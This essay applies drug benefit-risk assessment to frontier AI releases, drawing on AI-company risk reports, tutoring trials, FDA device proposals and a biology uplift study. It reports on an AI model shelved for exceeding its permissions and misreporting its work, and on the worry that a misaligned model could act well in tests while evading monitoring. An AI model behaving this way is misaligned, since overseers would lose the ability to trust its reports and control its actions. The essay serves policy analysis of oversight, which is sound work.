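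Anthropic treated the uncertain benefits and the uncertain costs of being at the frontier differently, though it had measured neither. It used the benefits as its reason for passing the test, and mentioned the cost, acceleration, as a caveat that is difficult to analyse. An assessor using the drug format would put both in the table and mark them as unmeasured.

The larger problem is that most of these benefits come from the company's position, not from a particular model. If staying at the frontier justifies the risk, the same argument applies to every model that keeps Anthropic there, and it applies equally to a fairly safe model and a riskier one of the same ability. The FDA would not approve a drug on the grounds that its profits would pay for the manufacturer's research, even if the research were excellent.

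Anthropic has a case for including the benefits of its own position. It argues that a company has to compete at the frontier to find out whether a safety practice is affordable, and that governments take Anthropic's warnings more seriously because it builds these systems. If that is right, the company's position could matter more than the direct usefulness of any single model, and an assessment that ignored it would leave out something important. Listing the benefits of the model and of the company separately would let a reader who doubts the frontier argument see what remains without it.

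Anthropic also wrote that it should not preserve its frontier position at all costs. It did not say how much sacrifice would be too much, whereas the assessor in the EMA's invented cancer example quantifies the trade-off.

### The August report

In February, Anthropic wrote that its argument might have to rely more on its section on benefits if the risks rose. Six months later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which act on goals their developers did not intend, from "very low but not negligible" to "low".

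Going by Mowshowitz's summary, the case for benefits in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August is longer but of the same type. The company points to:

- its delay in releasing Mythos Preview, a powerful model that it supplied through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing
- its refusal to support certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons
- its support for several state AI laws, and its opposition to a federal law that would override them
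- its safeguards and its rules on keeping data
- its work on the character, alignment and welfare of its models
- its publications about its models, its openness to independent checks and its work on job losses
- its support for especially beneficial uses

Anthropic again concluded that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test.

Several of these items reduce harm, so a drug assessment would put them under risk management, in the last row of the FDA's grid. Anthropic already accounts for its safeguards when it estimates the remaining risk. Listing them as a benefit too would count them twice, a mistake that a value tree should prevent. They could count as a benefit if they led other developers to improve their safeguards, but the evidence would have to come from those developers.

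The August report also disclosed a non-public model, which Anthropic calls Model 2. Axios reports that staff use it heavily for coding, semi-autonomous work, and generating data, and that the company has no current plans to release it. Mowshowitz suggested several good reasons for not releasing it. The model might be built for internal tasks, be too dangerous, or risk helping competitors.

Model 2 would be a good test of assessing each model separately, because its direct benefits go first to Anthropic. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, though it did not believe the work was going twice as fast. Faster research is the main reason to use such a model, but the policy also lists rapid automated research as a danger, so the same effect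 is both a benefit and a risk, as with some drugs.

### Whether a company can judge its own case

Mowshowitz responded to the August conclusion by saying that Anthropic "would think that" and obviously cannot be objective about it. He saw both sides of the argument itself and thought much depends on how the company acts in future. Anthropic earns money from the models in question, and its chief executive shares the final decision. It would be very surprising if a Risk Report ever concluded that the company should not exist in its present form.

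Anthropic has several checks on how it assesses risk. It promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and to admit when its models pose a significant risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. At least 200 employees see the full risk report, and staff can report breaches of the company's policy anonymously. The policy also requires that people with no financial interest in the company review some reports.

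Some of what Anthropic has disclosed is embarrassing, which suggests that the checks have had some effect. Mowshowitz describes a case from the August report in which conversations from a contractor that collects human feedback ran for almost a year without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The conversations involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. He called the reports a welcome surprise, since Anthropic did not have to publish such things. GovAI, an AI governance research group, also found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports improve transparency, though they still rely largely on the company's own account. GovAI worried that other companies would use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep.

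However, these checks deal mainly with risk. An outside reviewer may disagree with any of a report's key claims, which would include the claim about benefits, but the policy specifically calls for comment on the evidence on risks and how to reduce them. Two reviews from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, also focus on risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers misalignment in the August report, and *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers automated research in the February one.

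A manufacturer's claim of benefit is one of the things drug regulators question most, as the EMA did with lecanemab. Anthropic's policy does not assign anyone to question the company's account of the benefits.

### Why a safety case leaves benefits out

AI companies increasingly justify their decisions with safety cases, the kind of argument that Marcus wanted them to submit to a regulator. Anthropic has moved in this direction since it drew on safety-case methods to revise its policy in 2024. It now considers a fixed list of controls for future models too rigid, and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue.

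Its August analysis of misalignment, which takes up more than 60 pages, is a good example of how such an argument works. As Mowshowitz sets it out, the company divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances, where tests could miss it. For each part, the expected harm is a product:

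expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total risk is the sum of the three products. Anthropic argues for each factor separately, mostly using words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. For example, it claims that misalignment across many situations is very unlikely because its tests would probably have found it, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the harm from narrower misalignment.

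Many of the other claims rely on the claim that the models are bad at acting covertly. If they were good at it, they might behave well in tests and also evade the monitoring. The report acknowledges this. Mowshowitz doubts another claim, that the company has considered enough types of threat, because answers to eight listed dangers provide little evidence about a danger that isn't on the list.

The formula has no term for benefits, and it shouldn't have one, because a model's usefulness to cancer researchers is no evidence about whether it would sabotage anything. Leaving benefits out also protects the people who write the safety case from pressure to conclude that a valuable model is safe.

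A safety case can show that the expected harm is below some limit, but not that the limit is right. Choosing the limit means deciding how much risk is worth taking, and for what. In the drug format, a safety case would fill in the row on risk and risk management but not the rows on benefit, the condition and existing treatments. The two methods work well together because an assessor could copy the safety case's conclusion into the risk row and spend their effort on the others.

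### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a threshold rule. It sets two levels of danger, "high" and "critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the ability of AI to improve itself. Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the high level, it needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At the critical level, it also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. In that case the burden of proof was on the company, as Hinton wants.

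OpenAI has since added more checks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and from there to release. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar. The September 2025 version sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without further precautions. Before publicly releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case meant to show that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

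Meta said more about benefits in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, giving the potential benefits to society as the reason for developing advanced AI. It still based its decisions on the level of risk. Meta would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the danger. It would keep a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe inside the company, and it could release a model with moderate risk. Because Meta was then publishing the weights of its main models, the line between high and moderate risk applied to releases that it could not undo.

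When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it said publicly that the model had missed the company's standards. The company had evidence of both benefits and risks, since the model had made progress on long tasks but had lapses over permissions and reporting. An explanation based on a threshold doesn't show whether or how the company weighed the two.

This may well have been the right decision. A model that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is hardest to supervise on the long tasks it does best, so the risk would have grown with the benefit. But a drug assessor would also have asked whether the balance was better for a narrower use, as the EMA did with lecanemab. OpenAI could have asked whether the model was acceptable for tasks where it needed no special permissions and a person could easily check the results. It could also have estimated what users lost by waiting.

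## What are an AI system's benefits, and who receives them?

Estimating what people lose while a company holds back a model requires knowing what the model would have done for them. Drug assessors can usually cite a measured effect on patients, such as the extra time that lenvatinib held off thyroid cancer. Nobody has a comparable figure for a general-purpose AI model, although researchers have good figures for a few of its uses.

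### What would count as efficacy

FDA reviewers use an agreed end point to judge whether a drug works. The AI Now Institute points out that such agreement came only after a long history of disputes over what to measure and what counts as evidence. AI has no agreed end point, partly because the makers of general-purpose systems seldom make claims specific enough to test. A company that calls its new model "more capable", for example, has not said at what or for whom, so no trial could disprove the claim.

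*What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation*, the institute's summary of the experts' discussion, treats this lack of consensus as a good place for regulators to start. They could require a developer to say which problem a system addresses and what benefits it offers, and then check those claims.

Benchmark scores are the easiest stand-in for efficacy, but they have the same weakness as the amyloid readings for lecanemab. A system can do well in a controlled setting and fail in ordinary use. Sales are also evidence of efficacy, since people who keep paying for a tool presumably get something out of it. But Americans bought many useless medicines before 1962, when Congress began requiring proof that drugs work, and the institute argues that profit and growth shouldn't be the main measure of efficacy. The remaining option is to measure what happens to people, as drug trials do.

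The benefits of AI medical devices, such as software that looks for tumours on scans, should be relatively easy to establish, since the devices have a narrow purpose and identifiable patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had allowed onto the market by early December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a registered prospective trial, 12 had posted results, and three had a trial that measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search would have missed unregistered, unpublished trials, but there are probably not hundreds of those.

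This is mostly because of the legal standard. Clinical Research News' *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices took the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older device may have qualified in the same way, and Rodrigo Gameiro, a doctor and researcher at Harvard, is tracing how far back these chains go. Experts convened by the medical journal JAMA in 2025 also said that a company can get clearance without showing that patients do better, according to Tech Policy Press' *The challenge of evaluating AI products in healthcare*.

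The FDA requires substantial evidence of effectiveness for drugs, but for most AI devices it requires only that they be substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market. An "FDA for AI" that copied the device route could approve many products while learning very little about their benefits.

### Four trials of AI tutors

In education, researchers have tested AI in much the same way as companies test drugs. Four large randomised trials reported results in 2026.

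Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) gives the results of a trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers used Google's tutor in maths lessons. Oreopoulos and Low (*One Click Away*, 2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, with pupils in Tennessee who were behind in maths. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, 2026) tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland. Li, Bray and colleagues (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026) asked lecturers to design AI tools for their own classes.

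The effects in the table are in standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers compare results from different tests. A gain of 0.26 moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| Trial | Students | AI group | Control group | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763, in 48 school classes | Gemini in half of maths lessons for eight weeks | Usual maths lessons | +0.26 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49) |
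| Tennessee | Pupils in remedial maths at 18 schools, over two years | Khan Academy practice with Khanmigo | Usual remedial maths, including other software | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
| Maryland | 2,379, taught by 30 instructors | Optional assistant on the course website for one semester | The same or similar courses without it | −0.37 between sections of the same course, −0.29 across all courses |
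| 19 universities | 7,200, in 55 classes | Tools designed by the instructor | The same, one term later | +0.32 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) |

The details of each trial suggest a different conclusion from the last column alone, which could give the impression that AI tutoring helps about as much as it harms.

Google's trial had several strengths in its design. It randomised whole classes, trained the control teachers too, and hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests and score them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Google equates the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of normal progress in low- and middle-income countries, which is a lot for eight weeks. But by the same conversion, the confidence interval runs from about two months to about three years. Teachers also planned the lessons, and pupils worked in pairs and then discussed what they had learned as a class,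 so the gain can't be attributed to Gemini alone. Some pupils also dropped out of the data, as patients did in the lecanemab trial. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel, which presumably means those who sat both tests.

Oreopoulos and Low found gains in Tennessee close to what earlier research predicts for Khan Academy without a tutor, so the AI tutor, Khanmigo, may have added nothing. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

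In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, founder Sal Khan wrote that he wanted to "anchor on" another number from the same paper, 0.14, which is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. He was open about the adjustment, and the figure comes from the researchers. But a school that buys the program gets the effect on everyone enrolled, which is about half as large. Drug regulators face the same choice between estimates when a company offers one for patients who took every dose.

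The Maryland result looks alarming and is the hardest to interpret. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university's provost wanted evidence before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students, an approach closer to a regulator's than most AI buyers take. Grades fell, and students' recorded participation on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues think the assistant may have replaced activities that students learn from. Nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

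However, only about 15% of the students who had access ever used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that so little use can't plausibly produce such large effects. The arithmetic supports him. If the whole drop of 0.29 standard deviations came from 15% of students, each of them would have lost about two standard deviations, enough to move an average student to near the bottom of the class. Differences between instructors could explain part of the drop, since each group had only 15 and they don't all grade alike. The trial is decent evidence that offering this assistant didn't help, and much weaker evidence that it did harm.

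Li and colleagues think their result was positive because instructors knew their classes and could adapt the tools to them. That may be right, but the Maryland instructors also chose the course materials for their assistant. The trials also measured different outcomes, with Li's team comparing scores from supervised exams without AI and Liu's comparing final course grades. The 19-university trial covered 33 types of AI tool and was too small to show which of them worked. Exam scores rose in that trial while students' ratings of their courses did not, which shows that satisfaction is a poor measure of learning.

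Whether a study finds a benefit from AI can depend on which test it uses. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test they took without help, and the gain was still there a week later, but their essays were hardly any better.

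### Why these results don't add up to a model's benefit

Suppose a company wanted to turn such trials into the benefit row for its model. For each use, it would need roughly this:

benefit = people with access × share who use it × effect on those who do × value of that effect

It would then add up every use, from homework to tax questions to writing code. A company knows fairly well how many customers it has. The tutoring trials supply the middle two terms for a handful of products in particular schools, but hardly anyone has measured them for most other uses. No trial can supply the last term, because it is a judgment about how much a better maths score matters compared with, say, an hour saved at work. Drug assessors make the same kind of judgment, but they rarely compare more than about ten effects on the same patients.

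The company would also be giving the model credit for other people's work. The good and bad results above seem to differ because of how teachers used the tools and whether students bothered with them. Nobody tested a better model against a worse one. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks and reported a single result for both. That was reasonable if the purpose was to learn what happens in a real classroom, but a drug company that changed the molecule in the middle of a trial would have learned much less about either molecule.

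Products can change faster than researchers can test them. In January 2026, during the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default, and it later redesigned the tutor to start automatically during practice. The version that Oreopoulos and Low tested for most of two years no longer exists. The new one may well be better, since it addresses the problem they found.

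An assessor could still write an informative entry for one use. For tutoring, they might report that results range from a loss of about a third of a standard deviation to a gain of the same size, that the worst result is doubtful, and that the gains came where teachers built the AI into their courses. That would be more useful than claiming that the model "supports education". But the entry would cover only tutoring, and the company releasing the model has little control over whether schools use it in the way that worked.

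### What the economy-wide figures count

Economists can estimate effects on the whole economy instead of adding up individual uses. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, so it raised GDP by only about 0.3%. When the accompanying stock market boom is included, the total rises to about 0.6%, or some $200 billion a year going by his figures, and unemployment falls by about 0.3 percentage points.

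These are benefits of building AI rather than using it. The figure would at first be the same if the data centres stood idle. A drug assessor wouldn't count construction jobs at the factory as a benefit of the drug.

Furman's estimate leaves out any gain in productivity, which is the main way that using AI could make a country richer. He believes a small gain has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, which they mostly finished in June. They conclude that AI's effect on productivity across the economy appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so a small effect today is weak evidence about the effect in five years.

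The estimate also omits things that GDP measures badly or not at all, such as the value people get from a free chatbot. It covers only the United States, and it doesn't include harm except where harm reduces spending. It also covers the whole industry, and a company could not use any method in Furman's analysis to work out how much of the 0.6% depends on whether it releases its next model in March or in June.

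The AI boom has costs for people who never use AI, including some identified in the same analysis. Extra demand in an economy already near full employment raises interest rates, which holds back housing. Carollo and colleagues add that prices have risen for products data centres need, such as memory chips.

### Who gains and who is exposed

An average can hide large differences between the people who use a system. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started out stronger gained more. By the trial's estimates, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06, a quarter of the average effect. In Maryland, the estimated loss for students who were the first in their family to go to university was more than twice that of other students. Drug assessors examine subgroups separately to account for such differences, as the EMA did with ApoE4 carriers, and AI assessors could do the same.

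Non-users are harder to account for. Much of what a general-purpose model offers is a small benefit, such as a slightly better letter or an hour saved, to a very large number of people. If 50 million people each save an hour a year, the total is roughly the annual working time of 25,000 full-time employees. The harms can be severe and fall on a few people, such as a non-user who loses their savings to a fraudster using the model to write convincing messages.

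A drug can give many people mild relief and severely harm a few, but each patient who takes a painkiller can reasonably hope to benefit overall, including the one who later has a serious bleed. Someone defrauded with the help of an AI model may never have used it, in which case they had no expected benefit to weigh against the loss. Adding up benefits and harms across users and non-users can therefore give a favourable total even when the non-users bear only risk. Whether they could ever agree to that risk is a separate problem.

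Job applicants and borrowers can be in a similar position when an employer or a bank uses AI to judge them. The AI Now Institute notes that people judged this way often don't know about the system and may be unable to challenge it.

The FDA accepts less risk of serious harm from a drug when the people taking it may be healthy, as with preventive medicines, or when they already have safer options. This standard applies quite well to AI systems. Most people who use a chatbot are not in desperate need of it and have other ways to do the same task, so small conveniences would justify very little risk of serious harm. Help with a neglected disease could justify more.

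### Vaccines and opioids

The FDA considers different effects on other people depending on the type of drug. For products against infectious diseases, including vaccines, it considers risks related to transmission. For controlled substances, it considers misuse and accidental exposure among anyone who may get hold of the drug. Its 2019 draft guidance on opioid painkillers extends this to addiction and overdose, "for both patients and others". The SUPPORT Act, a federal law, recognises that the agency may include the risks of misuse in its assessments.

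Some of an AI system's benefits reach people who don't use it, much as vaccinating one person can protect others. If a security team uses a model to find and fix a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the fix is safer, including people who have never heard of the model. But an attacker can use the same model to find the flaw first, whereas a vaccine doesn't help anyone spread the disease.

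The FDA also describes both examples as risks, so they are less useful for assessing AI companies' broad claims about benefits to society, such as Anthropic's claim that competitors copy its safety methods. Epidemiologists can measure a vaccine's effect on transmission by counting cases, and an AI company that wanted credit for a similar effect would also need something to count.

Opioids are a closer analogy for AI misuse. The FDA considers the risks of misuse when it assesses them, which is a reason to include fraud in the assessment of a model even if its developer says that fraud is the fraudster's responsibility.

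Opioids are still far from an exact match for AI. Nearly everyone an opioid harms has taken it, with or without a prescription, while AI misuse can harm people who have never used the product. Health authorities have also counted opioid overdoses for years, so reviewers of a new painkiller can start from what similar drugs have done. There are no past cases of the worst kinds of AI misuse to count. Investigators could gather comparable figures for some other kinds, such as fraud, but they would have to establish that AI made a difference.

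Doctors and pharmacists also stand between opioid manufacturers and the public, with a professional duty to the patient and some power to refuse. The AI Now Institute calls such people an important second line of defence in medicine, and says that AI has no similar professional obligations. When the FDA estimates how much of an opioid will reach the wrong people, it can take prescribing limits into account. An AI developer making a similar estimate would have to rely mainly on its own filters and account checks, and on evidence about how often people get past them.

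## What replaces the patient population and the comparison treatment?

Reviewers can estimate how much of a new opioid will reach the wrong people partly because they know what the drug is for and who is meant to take it. Nobody can fill in an effects table without a stated use, a stated population and something to compare against. Lenvatinib's large advantage over placebo, for example, was measured in one group of patients in one trial. The advantage would probably be different if doctors gave it to people with a slower-growing cancer or compared it with another effective treatment.

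American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for a condition the FDA never considered. But the company has at least had to choose one use and prove that the drug works for it, and a doctor who prescribes it for something else can find out what the evidence covers.

### Users decide what a model is for

A company can release a general-purpose AI model without choosing a use. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a teenager all start using the same model. The hospital builds a symptom checker, which exposes its patients to the model's mistakes. The bank uses the model to sort loan applications, which exposes applicants who may never have heard of it. The teenager lets it answer his email, which exposes whoever writes to him. The developer assessed none of these uses and may never learn about some of them.

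The tools a model can use also matter. A person can ignore bad advice from a model that only writes text, but a model that can run programs or spend money can act on its own mistakes. Tests of the text-only version are weak evidence about what happens when the same model has those tools.

Medical regulators already have trouble with much narrower systems. The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, calls intended purpose a core principle of device regulation in its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, and warns that AI systems may show abilities beyond their validated scope. *Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine* argues that a provider cannot estimate the hazards of a medical language model from its intended use, and must also examine the trade-offs that come with adapting the model. If that is right for a model adapted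 to medicine, it applies even more to one with no stated purpose.

### Judging one use at a time

A regulator can respond by requiring a stated use for each AI product and assessing the product only for that use. In August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking for comments on how to do this for medical products. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses.

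Under this approach the FDA would assess the finished product that a patient or doctor uses, not a general model such as Claude or GPT. According to the law firm WSGR, good test results for the underlying model are unlikely to be enough, because a product's instructions, filters and screen design can change how well it performs.

Even a chatbot with a stated medical purpose will get questions that nobody planned for. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes an FDA idea based on how doctors qualify. Medical schools don't test students on every case they might see, and the agency thinks it may be unreasonable to test a device on every input it might receive. Testers would instead examine a set of abilities and then check the product in conditions closer to real care, which could mean anything from running it on old patient records to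 a randomised trial.

One of the abilities tested is staying within the product's medical role. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consulting firm that helps companies through FDA review, describes how testers would try to push a product out of its role with trick prompts, emotional pressure or a long conversation that drifts. The product would also fail if it refused questions it should answer. Any AI developer that states a use for its model could run this test.

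The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. In the FDA's examples, as given by Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose ranks high, although it is only advice. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep infection ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A company could not lower a product's ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer that tells the patient what to do.

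The FDA also suggests several comparators. Assessors could measure a product against a panel of qualified clinicians, the median clinician, or the care people would get without it, which might mean a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. When a doctor uses the product, they could assess the doctor and product together.

The choice of comparison can reverse the result. Suppose a symptom checker gives sound advice in 80 cases out of 100, a typical doctor does so in 90, and people deciding on their own make a sound decision in 60. The checker is 10 points worse than the doctor but 20 points better than people on their own. Someone who could see a doctor tomorrow may be worse off relying on it, while someone facing a three-month wait may be better off. So the company still has to say who the product is for, and somebody has to check who actually uses it.

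The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before sale if companies monitor their products more closely afterwards. The FDA asks whether it could do this, and Innolitics strongly favours it. Innolitics argues that a study before sale captures one version of a product in one group of people, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. It also acknowledges that the change would save companies money before they earn any revenue. But monitoring finds harm only after it has happened, which was the objection that dissenting EMA members raised to the lecanemab register. Many drug companies are also slow to finish the follow-up studies they owe the FDA.

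The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include AI developers and device makers, supports the two questions about independence and harm in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). But it says the FDA gives no consistent basis for answering them, so reviewers could rank similar products differently. It also fears that sharp dividing lines would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk.

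The Chamber would rather test specific tasks than general "competency", and report where a system works, where it fails and what remains uncertain. Its members have a commercial interest in lighter rules, but its position on this point is closer to drug regulation than the FDA's is. An exam works for doctors partly because a person who passes it usually also has ordinary judgment, but a language model can pass the same exam without anyone knowing how it will handle a different type of case.

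Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them.

*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by another law firm, Covington, notes that the FDA doesn't say which AI functions count as medical devices. This gap matters more for general-purpose models, because someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about chest pain is using it much as they would a symptom checker, and may act on the answer in the same way.

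Companies can give a general-purpose model a specific stated use by restricting most of what it can do. Innolitics cites an UpDoc product, cleared by the FDA in December 2025, in which a language model holds the conversation, a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions, and a clinician supervises. The developer of a general-purpose model can't restrict it this way without removing what most customers pay for. The developer could instead assess the ten or so most common uses and state that the rest are unassessed, which would be clearly better than just claiming the model is "more capable". But this method would leave out misuse, because people who want to commit fraud or build a weapon don't apply for permission.

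### Uplift trials

Researchers can study misuse with an uplift trial, an experiment that compares what people can do with access to an AI model to what a control group can do without it. The researchers choose the task and the population.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The researchers gave them safety training and four hours of practice with AI, but no instruction in biology.

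They then randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with the ordinary internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Assessors judged success without knowing which group a person belonged to. Set out like a drug's effects table, the main results look like this:

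| Effect | With AI | Internet only | Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | Very few successes; ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059) |
| Progress through the steps of each task | Ahead at 21 of 22 steps | Ahead at 1 of 22 | Intermediate progress, not success |

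The first row shows the outcome the researchers had registered in advance, on which AI made no detectable difference. After seeing how few people finished, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with AI (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They concluded that AI had not substantially increased completion but had probably helped a little.

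The null result on the main outcome doesn't show that the models were safe. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed about 13, two and a half times the control group's rate, to reach the usual 5% significance threshold on the researchers' test. A model that doubled a beginner's chances would most likely also have produced a null result. To have a good chance of detecting a 50% increase, from 6.6% to 9.9%, the researchers would have needed roughly 850 people in each group, each offered 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory.

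If a drug trial fails to show a benefit, the company doesn't get its approval, so uncertainty counts against the drug. When the question is harm, uncertainty could easily count in the drug's favour unless the regulator sets a limit beforehand. In 2008 the FDA set one for new diabetes drugs, requiring companies to show before approval that the top of the confidence interval for heart risk was below 1.8 times the comparator's. By that rule, the virus trial would have failed to rule out an unacceptable increase, since its interval reaches 2.62. An AI developer could state such a limit before a trial starts, and say what it will do if the interval crosses it.

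The result also covers only beginners working alone. The models might give a trained biologist or a well-funded group more help, or less. The study also tested mid-2025 models, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The paper came out in February 2026, about six months after the last session.

Participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for the trial. Between the second week and the last, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

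Tests on a computer cost less and can cover more subjects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 beginners from outside the sciences answered exam-style questions, and 47 with a science background worked on coding problems. However, scores on such tasks are less direct evidence about harm. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on biology benchmarks, but in the laboratory the same models often gave wrong answers at one of the harder stages.

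The laboratory trial's comparator also has a drawback for release decisions. The control group had no AI, and the other group could switch freely between three companies' models, so the trial estimates what AI as a whole added in 2025. A company deciding whether to release its next model would need another group using the models already on sale.

### Marginal risk

Comparing people who use a new model with people who use the models already on sale would give an estimate of marginal risk, the risk that the new model adds to what already exists. Drug assessors make a similar comparison when patients already have a treatment. If the old drug and the new one damage the liver equally often, a patient who switches faces no added risk of liver damage. But that patient stops taking the old drug, whereas a new AI model is usually sold alongside the existing ones, and someone with bad intentions can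 try them all.

The Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic has a clause for this argument. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, its Risk Report must include not only a fuller analysis of benefits but also:

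- how its models' abilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk

- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the comparison plays a major role. The extra approval is sensible, because any company can make this argument and outsiders can't easily check it. But Anthropic judges whether the industry's risk is high and whether the comparison played a major role. The clause also sets no level of total risk above which the argument is unacceptable. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company does promise a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

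The total risk from all deployed models can be much larger than the risk any one of them adds. Suppose five developers each have a model on the market, and each model independently has a 2% chance per year of causing some disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, yet each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds less than two percentage points.

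Now suppose the danger comes from one determined attacker, who has a 10% chance of appearing in a given year and tries every model. Each model's safeguards fail 60% of the time, independently of the others. The risk with *n* models on the market is then 10% × (1 − 0.4ⁿ).

| Yearly risk | Separate dangers | One attacker who tries every model |
|---|---|---|
| One model on the market | 2.0% | 6.0% |
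| Four models | 7.8% | 9.7% |
| Five models | 9.6% | 9.9% |
| Added by the fifth | 1.8 points | 0.15 points |

With a single attacker, the fifth developer adds almost nothing to the risk, and the same is true of each of the others when compared with the remaining four. All five could pass a strict test of marginal risk while the public faces a risk of nearly 10% a year. The order of release also matters. The first developer added six percentage points when it released its model, but once the fifth had released, the first could claim to be adding only 0.15.

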